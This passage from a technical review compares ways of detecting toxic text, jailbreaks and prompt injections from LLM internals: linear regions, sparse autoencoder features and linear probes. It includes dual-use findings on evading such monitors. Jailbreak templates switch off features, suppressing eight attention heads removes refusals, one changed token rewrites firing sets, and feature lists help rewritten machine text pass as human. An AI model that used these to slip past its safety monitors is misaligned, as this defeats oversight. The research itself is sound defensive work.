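and the output is p · z + (1 − p) · 0 = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is exactly SiLU. The share p can be read as the probability that the input is on the "on" side of the unit's boundary. For z = 3, p is 0.95 and the output is 2.86. For z = 0.1, p is 0.52 and the output is 0.05. An on/off code records a one in both cases. Balestriero and Baraniuk point out that hard membership contains no information about confidence, which depends on the distance to the boundary.

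The formula for linear regions does not describe the feed-forward layers of Llama 2 exactly, contrary to what Balestriero and colleagues conclude, because SwiGLU layers curve everywhere. Even if a ReLU replaced the SiLU factor that gates each unit, an active unit would compute (g · x)(u · x), where g and u are its two weight vectors. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) makes the same point about gated units in general, that they divide the space in the same way as ordinary ReLU units but the function on each piece is quadratic. The boundaries are still well defined, so a detector can record which gates are open (those with a positive g · x).

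### Why the regions are cones

The gates in Llama 2 and Mistral have no added constant, or bias. For any positive number c,

g · (cx) = c (g · x), so the sign stays the same;

|g · (cx)| / ‖g‖ = c |g · x| / ‖g‖, so the distance to the boundary is multiplied by c.

Every region is therefore an infinite cone starting at the origin. Multiplying an input by 10 moves it along a ray inside its cone, so no gate opens or closes. With a bias, scaling an input could open or close a gate. For example, if g · x is 2 and the bias is −1, the gate is open, but shrinking x to a quarter of its length gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which closes it.

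This matters because the model rescales each token's vector to a standard length before the feed-forward layer, and rescaling cannot change the region. The model also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which can change the region unless these constants are treated as part of the gate weights. The detector reads the vector after this step, so even its distances barely depend on the vector's original length.

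### Seven numbers per layer

For each token, the detector computes the share of gates that are open and the distance to the nearest boundary, which is the smallest value of |g · x| / ‖g‖ over all the gates. It summarises both over all the tokens in the text.

Suppose a layer has four gates whose weight vectors all have length 1, and a text has three tokens. The gate scores are (3, −1, 2, 0.4) for the first token, (1, −2, −0.6, 3) for the second and (−1, −2, 0.2, −4) for the third. The shares of open gates are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the distances to the nearest boundary are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The seven features are:

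| Feature | Value in the example | Type of information |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of open gates | 0.5 | Firing pattern |
| Lowest share | 0.25 | Firing pattern |
| Highest share | 0.75 | Firing pattern |
| Standard deviation of the share | 0.25 | Firing pattern |
| Smallest distance | 0.2 | Continuous |
| Average distance | 0.4 | Continuous |
| Standard deviation of the distance | 0.2 | Continuous |

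Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers, which gives 224 features per text.

The first four features are derived geometrically, but they are closely related to Zhou and colleagues' counts of active neurons. These four features do not record which gates are open, so they do not identify the linear region.

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) gives an example of a change that the share of active neurons can miss. In a late layer of GPT-2 Small, seven neurons are usually on and an eighth is usually off. When all seven were on, the eighth fired for 0.5% of tokens. When all seven were off, it fired for 94.7%, and the layer's output was 2.8 times as large. Going from the first state to the second turns off seven of the layer's 3,072 neurons and turns on one, which on its own lowers the share of active neurons by only 0.2 percentage points.

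On/off states can preserve a lot of information if they record which neurons are active. Balogh used them to predict whether a token needs the layer's nonlinear processing. The predictions were correct 79.2% of the time, compared with 78.8% using activation values. The on/off states were less useful for predicting how strongly the layer would respond, explaining 22% of the variance compared with 36% for activation values.

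### How well the features detected toxic text

Balestriero and colleagues first tested whether the features could identify a text's source. The seven sources were computer code, mathematics, legal documents, biomedical abstracts, patents, general-knowledge questions, and non-toxic Wikipedia comments from the public Jigsaw competition. A linear classifier on the Llama 2 features separated each source from the others with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Each type of feature also worked on its own, though the smallest distance did slightly worse than the rest. On/off information was therefore enough to identify the source. The researchers did not report the same comparison for toxicity.

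In the main toxicity test, the toxic texts were Jigsaw comments labelled as toxic, plus about 20,000 documents into which the researchers had inserted a toxic sentence at a random position. The non-toxic texts were the original documents and the general-knowledge questions. The table compares the detector with six publicly available toxicity classifiers, which are smaller language models fine-tuned for the task.

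| Detector | AUROC | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, all layers, linear classifier | 0.992 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B, all layers, linear classifier | 0.985 | 0.066 |
| Llama-2-7B, first three layers, random forest | 0.947 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B, first three layers, random forest | 0.937 | 0.006 |
| Best dedicated classifier | 0.821 | 0.008 |
| Other five dedicated classifiers | 0.652 to 0.799 | 0.005 to 0.017 |

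A random forest is a classifier that combines many decision trees. The three-layer version is as fast as the dedicated classifiers because it can stop before the language model processes its remaining layers. Either version would add little work for an operator who already runs Llama 2, since the model computes the gate scores anyway.

The comparison gives the new detector an advantage because it was trained on the same kinds of text used in the test. The dedicated classifiers were ready-made, and most had been trained on short comments. Models of their type typically process at most 512 tokens, so they may not have processed a toxic sentence inserted late in a long document.

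A bigger problem is that the main test left out non-toxic Wikipedia comments. Every Wikipedia comment in it was toxic, so a detector could score well by recognising Wikipedia comments, and these features separate such comments from other text almost perfectly. Suppose that comments and altered documents each make up half of the toxic texts, and that the non-toxic texts are documents and questions in a ratio of four to three. A detector that recognised only the source would rate comments highest and questions lowest, and would rate a document the same with or without an inserted sentence. Its AUROC would be 0.5 + 0.5 × (3/7 + 4/7 × 0.5), or about 0.86, higher than that of any dedicated classifier in the table.

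When the researchers added the non-toxic comments, the linear classifier's AUROC fell to 0.898 for Llama 2 and 0.881 for Mistral. They did not report the dedicated classifiers' results on this harder test. They attribute the drop to mislabelling, and give examples of plainly abusive comments that the Jigsaw raters had marked as non-toxic. But mislabelling could explain the whole drop only if about 19% of all the texts labelled non-toxic were actually toxic, assuming those texts scored like other toxic texts. The raters marked only about 10% of the comments as toxic, so they would have had to miss far more toxic comments than they found. Most of the drop is probably due to the main test having left out the non-toxic comments.

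Recognising the source would not be enough to score 0.992, because the detector also had to separate altered documents from unaltered ones. But a hateful sentence in the middle of a patent or a file of code is out of place as well as toxic, and the lowest share, the highest share and the standard deviations are well suited to detecting a passage unlike the rest. Inserting harmless sentences into other documents would have shown whether the detector was responding to toxicity or to text that was out of place.

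Some features also depend on text length. If each token's distance to the nearest boundary were equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the smallest distance would average 0.09 in a text of 10 tokens and 0.01 in a text of 100. A classifier could therefore use the smallest distance to help tell short comments from long documents, whatever they say.

The researchers also tested the features on the Jigsaw competition's own task, predicting six types of toxicity in Wikipedia comments, which avoids the problem of mixed sources. Using gradient-boosted trees, another method that combines decision trees, they report an average AUROC of 0.9988 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.9885 for the best leaderboard entry. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.898 in the other test, or with the claim that the labels are unreliable, since a nearly perfect score would mean predicting the raters' mistakes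 too. A linear classifier using 10% of the training labels scored 0.863 on a separate split of the competition data. The 0.9988 score needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

### The missing linear probe

Balestriero and colleagues did not train a linear probe on the activations of the same layers. They object that classifiers on activations need labels and require someone to choose the right layer. Their own classifier avoids that choice because it can use features from all 32 layers at once, but it still needs labelled examples of toxic text. It needs relatively few of them. In the harder test, using 5% of the training labels lowered the AUROC for Llama 2 only from 0.898 to 0.878. A probe might need more labels because it has 4,096 weights per layer instead of seven.

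The experiments show that 224 summary numbers retain enough information to separate these collections of text. Without a probe trained on the activations for comparison, they cannot show whether the geometric features improve on the activations, match them or lose much of their information. The features beat the dedicated classifiers, but a probe trained on the same examples might have done so too.

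Results on a related task suggest that the probe would have been competitive. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) looked for directions in the activations that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. On four instruction-tuned models, two such directions had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99, even though each was tested on activations extracted in a different way from those used to find it. Linear methods did less well in three Qwen2.5 models, where two ways of fitting the direction gave AUROCs below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, while a score based on angles stayed above 0.95.

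Poorly chosen non-toxic texts could also have misled a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. A fair comparison would therefore train both detectors on the same examples, using non-toxic texts that resemble the toxic ones in source, length and vocabulary.

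### Few follow-ups

Almost nobody seems to have pursued this approach to detection, and nobody appears to have independently replicated the toxicity results. Two of the three researchers, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, returned to region geometry in 2024, but to study reasoning. Ma and Wolfinger (2026) use regions to interpret the model rather than to flag inputs. In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, they follow a token's vector from region to region to work out which concept it represents at each layer.

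The most closely related recent work is *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses distances to the boundaries between regions to detect when a model is making things up. Its regions are in the output layer, and each contains the vectors for which the model would choose a particular next token. The distance from a vector to the boundary with another token's region is approximately the difference between the two tokens' logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If the logits are 8 and 6 and that length is 4, the distance is about 0.5. A larger distance means the model is more certain. This is a continuous-activation detector, and it does not use the regions of the feed-forward layers.

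*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes another geometric detector, which does not use linear regions. It treats the tokens of a prompt as a cloud of points and estimates, at each layer, how many dimensions the cloud effectively occupies. A linear probe on these estimates recognised malicious prompts with 90% to 95% accuracy.

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) use the same distance formula as the toxicity detector to explain why some networks resist adversarial examples. They argue that massive activations, a handful of values in a token's vector that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, push the vector away from the boundaries. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, setting the four largest activations to zero raised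 the average number of boundaries close to an input from 11.65 to 43.09. Setting four random activations to zero left the average almost unchanged, at 11.62.

This could be a problem for the three distance features. Massive activations barely depend on a text's content and often occur at its first token, full stops and line breaks. If the first token is 1.0 from the nearest boundary and every other token is 0.1 away, the average distance is 0.19 in a text of 10 tokens and 0.11 in a text of 100. The average would then vary with length and punctuation even if the wording made no difference.

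## Sparse features against ordinary activations on malicious prompts

Neither Zhou et al. nor Balestriero et al. compared their detectors with a linear probe trained on the same examples. Researchers have made that comparison for sparse autoencoder features on more than 100 tasks. Most of these studies use the strength of each feature as well as whether it fires. Their results are still relevant to firing sets, because the feature values already determine which features fire. However, the binary form may be easier for a simple classifier to use.

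### A contest over 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. Ordinary probes read these activations directly. For a sparse probe, they ran the activations through a sparse autoencoder, picked the k features (16 or 128) whose average value differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a linear classifier on those features.

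A researcher who tries many sparse probes and reports the one with the best test score will make sparse probes look good by luck. To avoid this, the researchers simulated a practitioner who chooses the method with the best score on validation data, then tests it on separate data. The practitioner started with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. If sparse probes are useful, adding them to the options should raise the test score.

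With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUROC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected sparse features to help more under difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. Sparse probes did not meaningfully improve average performance under any of these conditions.

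Sparse probes beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of tasks. On a sample of 60 tasks, their win rate rose to 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while the ordinary probes used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

Sparsity itself seemed to make the probes worse. Probes did better when the autoencoder had more active features per token, as Karmacharya and colleagues had found with images, and when k was larger. Eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024 showed a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

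The last test changed the texts between training and testing, for example by translating them. Ordinary probes often generalised better than probes on sparse features. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French translations, because it does not fire on the French phrase. A firing set does not record when a text comes close to activating a feature.

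### Results that favour bits

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report the most favourable results for bits. They tested three Gemma 2 models on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in five languages. For each feature i, they add up its values f over all the tokens t of a text and turn the total into a bit:

Fᵢ = Σₜ fₜ,ᵢ, and the bit is 1 if Fᵢ > 1 and 0 otherwise.

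A feature that fires at 0.3 on four tokens has a total of 1.2 and gets a one, while a feature that fires once at 0.9 gets a zero. The code is not quite a firing set, since a feature can fire and still get a zero.

A linear classifier on these bits beat both a classifier based on word frequencies and a probe on the model's ordinary activations. Keeping the values of only the 20 or 50 strongest features per token sometimes did slightly better than the bits, but selecting those features took extra computation.

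The bits cover the whole text while the ordinary probe reads only the last token, so the comparison with ordinary activations has the flaw that Kantamneni and colleagues identified. In their own experiments, converting features to bits did not significantly help. The bits may therefore preserve most of the useful information in the feature values, as Johnston and colleagues' count of never-seen features did, without being better than ordinary activations.

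### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Gallifant and colleagues trained and tested on examples from the same datasets, as most studies of malicious prompts do. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates a detector's scores. The study combines 18 public datasets, which together contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as an e-mail.

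Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can label these prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from, without detecting an attack. To remove this advantage, Fomin trained on all the datasets except one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Two datasets built on the same password-extraction task counted as one, which left 17 rounds. The table compares the AUROC of linear probes in this test with their AUROC in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing.

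| Model | Cross-validation | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance that a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random malicious one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. The drop in performance also varies unpredictably. InjecAgent is a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools. Without having trained on it, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

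The probe on ordinary activations had an AUROC of 0.912, while a probe on sparse features of the same model scored 0.838 in the same test. The two probes use different layers, but this does not explain the gap, because an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's layer was about as accurate as the one in the table. Fomin notes that the result agrees with that of Kantamneni and colleagues. It also agrees with a March 2025 report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which announced negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and lowered the priority of research on them.

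The results for individual datasets are less one-sided. The next table gives the share of prompts that each probe on Llama classified correctly, for eight of the datasets and overall.

| Dataset left out | Content | Ordinary activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Injections in e-mails, code and tables | 63.1% | 26.1% |
| LLMail | Injections in e-mails | 71.4% | 58.4% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 79.4% | 65.2% |
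| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly jailbreaks | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool output | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| Enron | Harmless e-mails | 82.6% | 85.7% |
| All 17, weighted by size | | 81.8% | 74.5% |

The sparse probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17 datasets, usually by a few points, but less accurate overall because it did much worse on a few large ones. BIPIA alone accounts for about 5.3 of the 7.3 points between the two totals. Without it, the totals would be about 85.0% for ordinary activations and 82.5% for the sparse probe. A developer worried mainly about jailbreaks might see little difference between the two probes, but one whose model reads other people's e-mail would have good reason to prefer ordinary activations.

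On Gemma-3-27B, sparse features did better instead, with 76.2% accuracy against 68.3% for ordinary activations. This gap may come more from the threshold than from the features. The ordinary probe's AUROC was 0.920, and a probe that ranks prompts that well should classify well over 68.3% of them correctly with a suitable threshold. On Llama-3.3-70B, the best ordinary probe was slightly ahead, at 83.0% against 81.2%, but the sparse probe caught every attack in InjecAgent, while the ordinary probe on the same layer caught 28.7%.

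### Features that recognise the dataset

Sparse features make it easier to investigate what a probe has learned, but they also make it easier to tell which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time with sparse features and 86.4% with ordinary activations from the same layer, against 5.6% for guessing. This difference may be one reason the sparse probe generalised worse on Llama.

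To find the features responsible, Fomin compares a feature's weight w in the full classifier with its weight w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ after training without dataset i. The feature's retention is

r = minᵢ (w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. If leaving out one dataset lowers the weight to 1.8 and leaving out another lowers it to 0.06, the feature's retention is 0.06/2.0 = 0.03, so nearly all of its apparent value came from the second dataset. Features with a retention below 0.5 count as shortcuts.

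Of the 50 features with the largest weights on each model, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. Six of the Llama shortcuts depended on Mosscap. Every Mosscap prompt comes with the same instruction to guard a secret password, so any feature that responds to this instruction identifies the dataset. The shortcut counts depend on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 would give 7 and one of 0.7 would give 28.

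How often a feature fires is not enough to show whether it is a shortcut. On Llama, 29 of the 50 features fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. These would be natural choices for a firing-set detector, but six of them were shortcuts.

Deleting the 14 shortcut features did not solve the problem. The average AUROC on datasets with both malicious and harmless prompts went from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin tried seven remedies, and the best raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. Some of the signals that identify a dataset also identify attacks, so removing them makes attacks harder to detect.

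### Jailbreaks switch features off

A detector that looks for unfamiliar active features relies on attacks switching features on. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, found that jailbreaks mostly switch off the features selected by their method, CC-Delta. CC-Delta defends against jailbreaks by changing the model's activations, but how it selects features is also informative for detection.

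They take a harmful request that a jailbreak template contains word for word, and run it through the model both alone and inside the template. The method then proceeds in four steps:

1. For each feature, it averages the values over the tokens of the request, leaving out the tokens of the template.
2. It subtracts the average inside the template from the average for the request alone. If a feature has values of 4 and 2 on a two-token request alone, and 1 and 0 inside the template, the difference is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.
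3. It discards features that change in more than 95% of the pairs, and keeps those that a statistical test finds to shift consistently in one direction.
4. It ranks the remaining features by the size of their median difference, divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

The researchers used 2,020 pairs from five jailbreak templates. On Llama-3.1-8B, all of the top 25 features were weaker inside the templates, and only six fired on any training example there. The top feature, which responds to text about legal limits on speech, fell from an average activation of 11.9 to 2.7, and the next seven did not fire at all.

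Suppose a harmful request activates features 12, 40, 77 and 903 on its own, but only 12 and 77 inside a jailbreak. Counting never-seen features, as Johnston and colleagues do, would reveal nothing new in the second set. Looking for missing features would not help much either, because most harmless prompts also don't activate features 40 and 903, and an operator doesn't have the plain request to compare with the jailbroken prompt.

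Jailbreaks may still switch on new features that this comparison misses. It leaves out the template's own tokens, where an attack may be easiest to spot. Zhou and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the whole prompt and found that attack prompts activated more units than ordinary prompts. The third step also removes any feature that nearly every template switches on. Assogba and colleagues exclude these features because they probably reflect the style of the templates, but a detector could use them.

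It is also unclear what the suppressed features represent. Their automatic labels include music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. The 12 highest-ranked features have nearly equal averages on plain requests, between 10.8 and 11.9, which would be surprising if each responded to a different subject. They may be responding to something other than harm that the plain requests share, such as their position near the start of the prompt.

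The selected features do work well for defence. Assogba and colleagues push them back towards their values on plain harmful requests, which makes the model more likely to refuse. They tested this against PAIR, an attack that rewrites a prompt for up to twenty rounds in response to the model's replies. On Llama, the safety score rose from 0.17 to 0.67 when they allowed each measure of usefulness to fall by up to 0.25. A similar method using ordinary activations reached only 0.18 under the same limit.

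The advantage comes from pushing the activations in a better direction. Because the decoder is linear apart from a constant, the intervention amounts to adding one fixed vector, which the developers can compute in advance. Doing so cut the extra time per token on Llama from 2.2 to 0.08 milliseconds. A firing-set detector cannot save time this way, because it has to run the encoder to find out which features fire.

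### Harm signals that survive a jailbreak

A jailbreak that suppresses some signals may leave others intact. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for intact signals in the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer that move information between tokens. They computed the model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and traced it back to each head to get a vector r. They then scored the head by the inner product ⟨o, r⟩, where o is the head's output at the end of the instruction.

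The analysis required pairs in which the model refused a plain request but complied with a jailbroken version. About 10,000 attack prompts gave only 176 such pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. In the first 13 layers of Llama-3, 80 heads responded to harmful requests about equally strongly with and without the attack. Another 21 responded more weakly under attack, and 17 responded more strongly.

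The weakened heads matter for refusal. When the researchers suppressed eight of them, Llama-3 complied with 95% of plain harmful requests, up from about 0%. Suppressing 21 random heads raised compliance only to 4%. The split between weakened and strengthened heads came from the templates. The request's tokens affected both groups similarly, but the template's tokens pushed the weakened heads down by about 1.5 standard deviations and the strengthened ones up by about the same amount.

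In the middle layers, the average size of the refusal signal under attack was 72% of its size on plain harmful requests in Llama-3, and 56% in Llama-2. A detector that uses the signal's value can still work with a weakened signal, but converting the value to an on/off bit may lose it, depending on the threshold. If a head scores 1 on harmless prompts, 10 on plain harmful requests and 6 on jailbreaks, a threshold of 8 would give the jailbreaks the same bit as the harmless prompts.

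Yin and colleagues built a detector that combines values from many places in the network where harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly different values. It requires no training in the usual sense, but choosing those places requires examples of both types of prompt. On ten datasets, its average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes) was 0.888 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a model trained to detect harmful content. With Llama-2-7B, the detector's average was 0.752.

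These results are compatible with those of Assogba and colleagues because one study measured sparse features on the tokens of the request, while the other measured attention heads at the end of the whole instruction. Nobody has tested whether sparse features at the end of the instruction preserve the surviving signals.

### Alarms that people can read

The best argument for sparse features is that people can inspect them. An ordinary probe on Llama-3.1-8B computes a score from 4,096 weights, none of which has an obvious meaning. A sparse detector can list the features that triggered an alarm, with a short description of each.

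In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) took this idea furthest by building a filter, also known as ConceptGuard, entirely from on/off rules. They trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the first attention layer of Llama-3.2-1B and found 134 features that responded to meaningful content. A feature counts as on if its value exceeds its own threshold, usually its average plus about three standard deviations. A rule then decides whether to block the prompt. The table compares four rules, each at its best settings, with the model's own refusals and Llama Guard, a separate safety model.

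| Rule or model | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature on | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 activations in the whole prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 8 features on at the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| At least 10 activations in the whole prompt | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 39.2% | 0.0% |

Each alert from the best rule can be traced to the token that triggered it and the features active on that token. But if one request in 1,000 were harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the rule would block 79 of the 100 harmful ones and about 21,600 harmless ones. Aswal and Hudelot did not compare their rules with a probe on ordinary activations, and they seem to have chosen the settings using the same 500 prompts on which they report results.

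The alarms also give an operator little information about why a prompt looks dangerous. Of the 134 features, 131 responded strongly to prompts in the category "illegal and dangerous activities", and every feature responded to several categories.

Fomin gives an example of a more specific explanation. The prompt asks the model to play an AI from a parallel universe and explain how to make "energetic materials". Each feature's contribution to the alarm is its weight times its value. The largest contribution, 9.84 × 1.62 = 15.9, comes from a feature labelled "toxic roleplay", and others in the top ten refer to chemicals, explosives or ignoring safety rules. These labels give a useful account of the prompt, but the third-largest contribution comes from a feature for foreign languages or encoded text, even though the prompt is in plain English.

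That feature has a small weight, 1.77, but a high value, 6.09. If every active feature had a value of 1, it would fall from third to tenth among the ten features listed. A classifier trained on binary values would have different weights, so the exact order is only illustrative, but discarding the original values could change the explanation as well as the score.

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested whether on/off features are easier to understand. Many ordinary sparse features match their descriptions only when they fire strongly, so the researchers trained autoencoders whose features can only be zero or one. These features were significantly more interpretable, but they reconstructed the model's activations less accurately, and more of them fired extremely often without any clear meaning. When the interpretability scores were adjusted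 for how often features fire, the ordinary autoencoders did slightly better, so on/off features had no clear advantage in interpretability either.

Dugan and colleagues provide the best evidence that people can use such explanations to audit a detector, though their subject is machine-written text. They had a language model describe each feature, tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active, and kept only the features that passed. Some detectors got worse with only these features. The classifier on the unchanged language model caught 61.3% of machine-written texts from unfamiliar sources, down from 81.8%. When the researchers first trained the autoencoders further on relevant text, the restriction did not hurt performance, and the detector caught 89.2%.

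The comparison did not include a linear probe on the unchanged model's ordinary activations. The sparse detectors' advantage over the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar text may therefore come from leaving the model unchanged rather than from the sparse features.

Every trained detector was almost perfect at recognising machine-written peer reviews, which made the researchers suspicious. The audit showed that one of the most important features responded to double colons after bold headings. It fired on 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. An auditor can then decide whether a formatting habit is acceptable evidence against a reviewer. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar shortcut, a feature that detected machine-written text mostly by responding to punctuation. But they could also find this shortcut with an ordinary probe, by running the probe over 2.8 million tokens and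 looking at where it responded most.

Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were true by rewriting texts to remove one feature at a time. The change in the detector's score correlated with the feature's stated importance, at 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for more varied texts. The explanations can also help someone avoid detection. When a language model rewrote machine-written texts with a general instruction to sound more human, at most 8.7% passed as human. When it was given the list of active features and could revise each text three times, 60% to 100% passed.

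## How easily a sparse firing set can be changed

How much an input has to change before its firing pattern does depends on how close its units are to their thresholds. For a ReLU unit with weights w and constant b, the shortest change to the input x that flips its bit has length

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖.

For the input (0.8, 0.6) in the three-unit network from the first section, the first two bits flip after moves of 0.8 and 0.6. The third unit's sum is 0.4 and its weights, (1, 1), have length about 1.41, so its bit flips after a move of 0.4/1.41, or 0.28. That move leads to (0.6, 0.4) and changes the code from 111 to 110.

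Moving in the opposite direction crosses no boundary, so the code stays at 111 however large the output grows. An attacker who can get the desired output by moving in that direction never has to change the pattern.

Short moves are also hard to notice when they are spread across many inputs. Changing every pixel in a 784-pixel image by 0.01 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.28.

### Noise, tolerance and competition

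Harmless noise also flips bits. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects both inputs of the small network, the third bit flips about 0.2% of the time at (0.8, 0.6), but 47% of the time at (0.50, 0.51), which is 0.007 from the boundary.

More units flip in larger layers. If each of 1,000 units has an independent 1% chance of flipping, ten will flip on average, and the whole pattern will stay the same only about once in 23,000 tries. To keep false alarms below 1%, a monitor would have to accept up to 18 flips. It would then accept more than 10³⁸ patterns around each stored one, and an attacker needs to reach only one of them. Cheng's provably robust monitor limits the tolerance to bits that a small change could flip, but an attacker can flip those bits too.

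In a top-k autoencoder, features also compete for places. Feature i loses its place when the score of a feature j outside the set overtakes its own. The shortest change in the model's activations that causes this has length

(sᵢ − sⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖,

where the s's are the current scores and the w's are the features' encoder weights. In the earlier example with k = 2, the first feature (0.9) kept its place ahead of the fifth (0.8) by a margin of 0.1. If the weight vectors of the first and fifth features have length 1 and are at right angles, a shift of 0.07 is enough to swap them. The first feature can drop out even if its own score stays at 0.9, because the fifth may simply rise above it.

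### What one changed token can do

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how far an attacker can alter a firing set by changing a single token. The goal was either to make the set as different as possible from the original or to make it resemble that of an unrelated text. For each goal, they targeted either the whole set or one chosen feature, and either replaced a token or added one at the end, which gives eight settings.

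The models were Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of up to 131,000 features. One group of tests paired harmful requests with harmless prompts. The others used news headlines, positive and negative sentences, and texts about art and science.

Overlap here means the share of their k most active features that two texts have in common, where k is the number of features active for the unrelated text. If k is 50 and the texts share 15 of these features, the overlap is 30%. The Jaccard overlap of the same two sets is 15/85, or 18%.

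One token was enough to cut the overlap with the original firing set to roughly 20% to 30%, despite the hope in SafetyNet that discrete codes would be hard to manipulate. Imitating a particular unrelated text was harder, but one token still nearly doubled the overlap, which had started below 30% for the two larger models.

Attacks on individual features usually changed more than 60% of the features they targeted, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. They consistently failed only at switching on the features that were least active on the original text, probably because many of those were dead. Li and colleagues also switched off features with clear, well-documented meanings.

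These results suggest that it is easier to avoid matching known bad firing sets than to match known good ones. A harmful prompt that keeps only a quarter of its original set would probably no longer match a stored harmful example. But its new set may not look normal either, so a detector of unfamiliar sets might still flag it. The study did not test either kind of detector.

A monitor cannot fix this by requiring a closer match, because harmless edits also change the set. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap with the original to between 66% and 73%. The best imitations of an unrelated text came within about 15 percentage points of this, which leaves little room for a threshold that separates the two. However, the synonyms never flipped any of the individually chosen features. Many of these features were among the most active for the text, so they were probably far from their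 firing thresholds.

### Did the activations change less?

Li and colleagues conclude that the model's activations barely moved while the firing set changed. If so, a detector that reads activation values would have been steadier than one that reads the firing set, but their evidence is indirect. They trained linear probes on the activations to recognise a broad property of each text, such as whether a prompt is harmful, and ran them on the altered texts. The share of relevant texts that the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. For harmful prompts, it rose by 2.3 points on the smaller Gemma model, 0.8 on the larger one and zero on Llama.

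This is good evidence that the activations still contained the property, but it does not show that a probe would withstand an attack aimed at it, because these attacks targeted the sparse features. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far directly attacked a linear classifier on image activations, it failed almost completely. The comparison also did not include a probe on the sparse features. A classifier that weighs thousands of features might have recognised a harmful prompt even after most of the prompt's firing set had changed.

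*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares activations and sparse codes directly, though the change came from fine-tuning rather than from an attack. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and kept the original model's autoencoder. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models on the same texts, at layer 22 of 26.

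| Fine-tuning task | Activations | Sparse codes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Using software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

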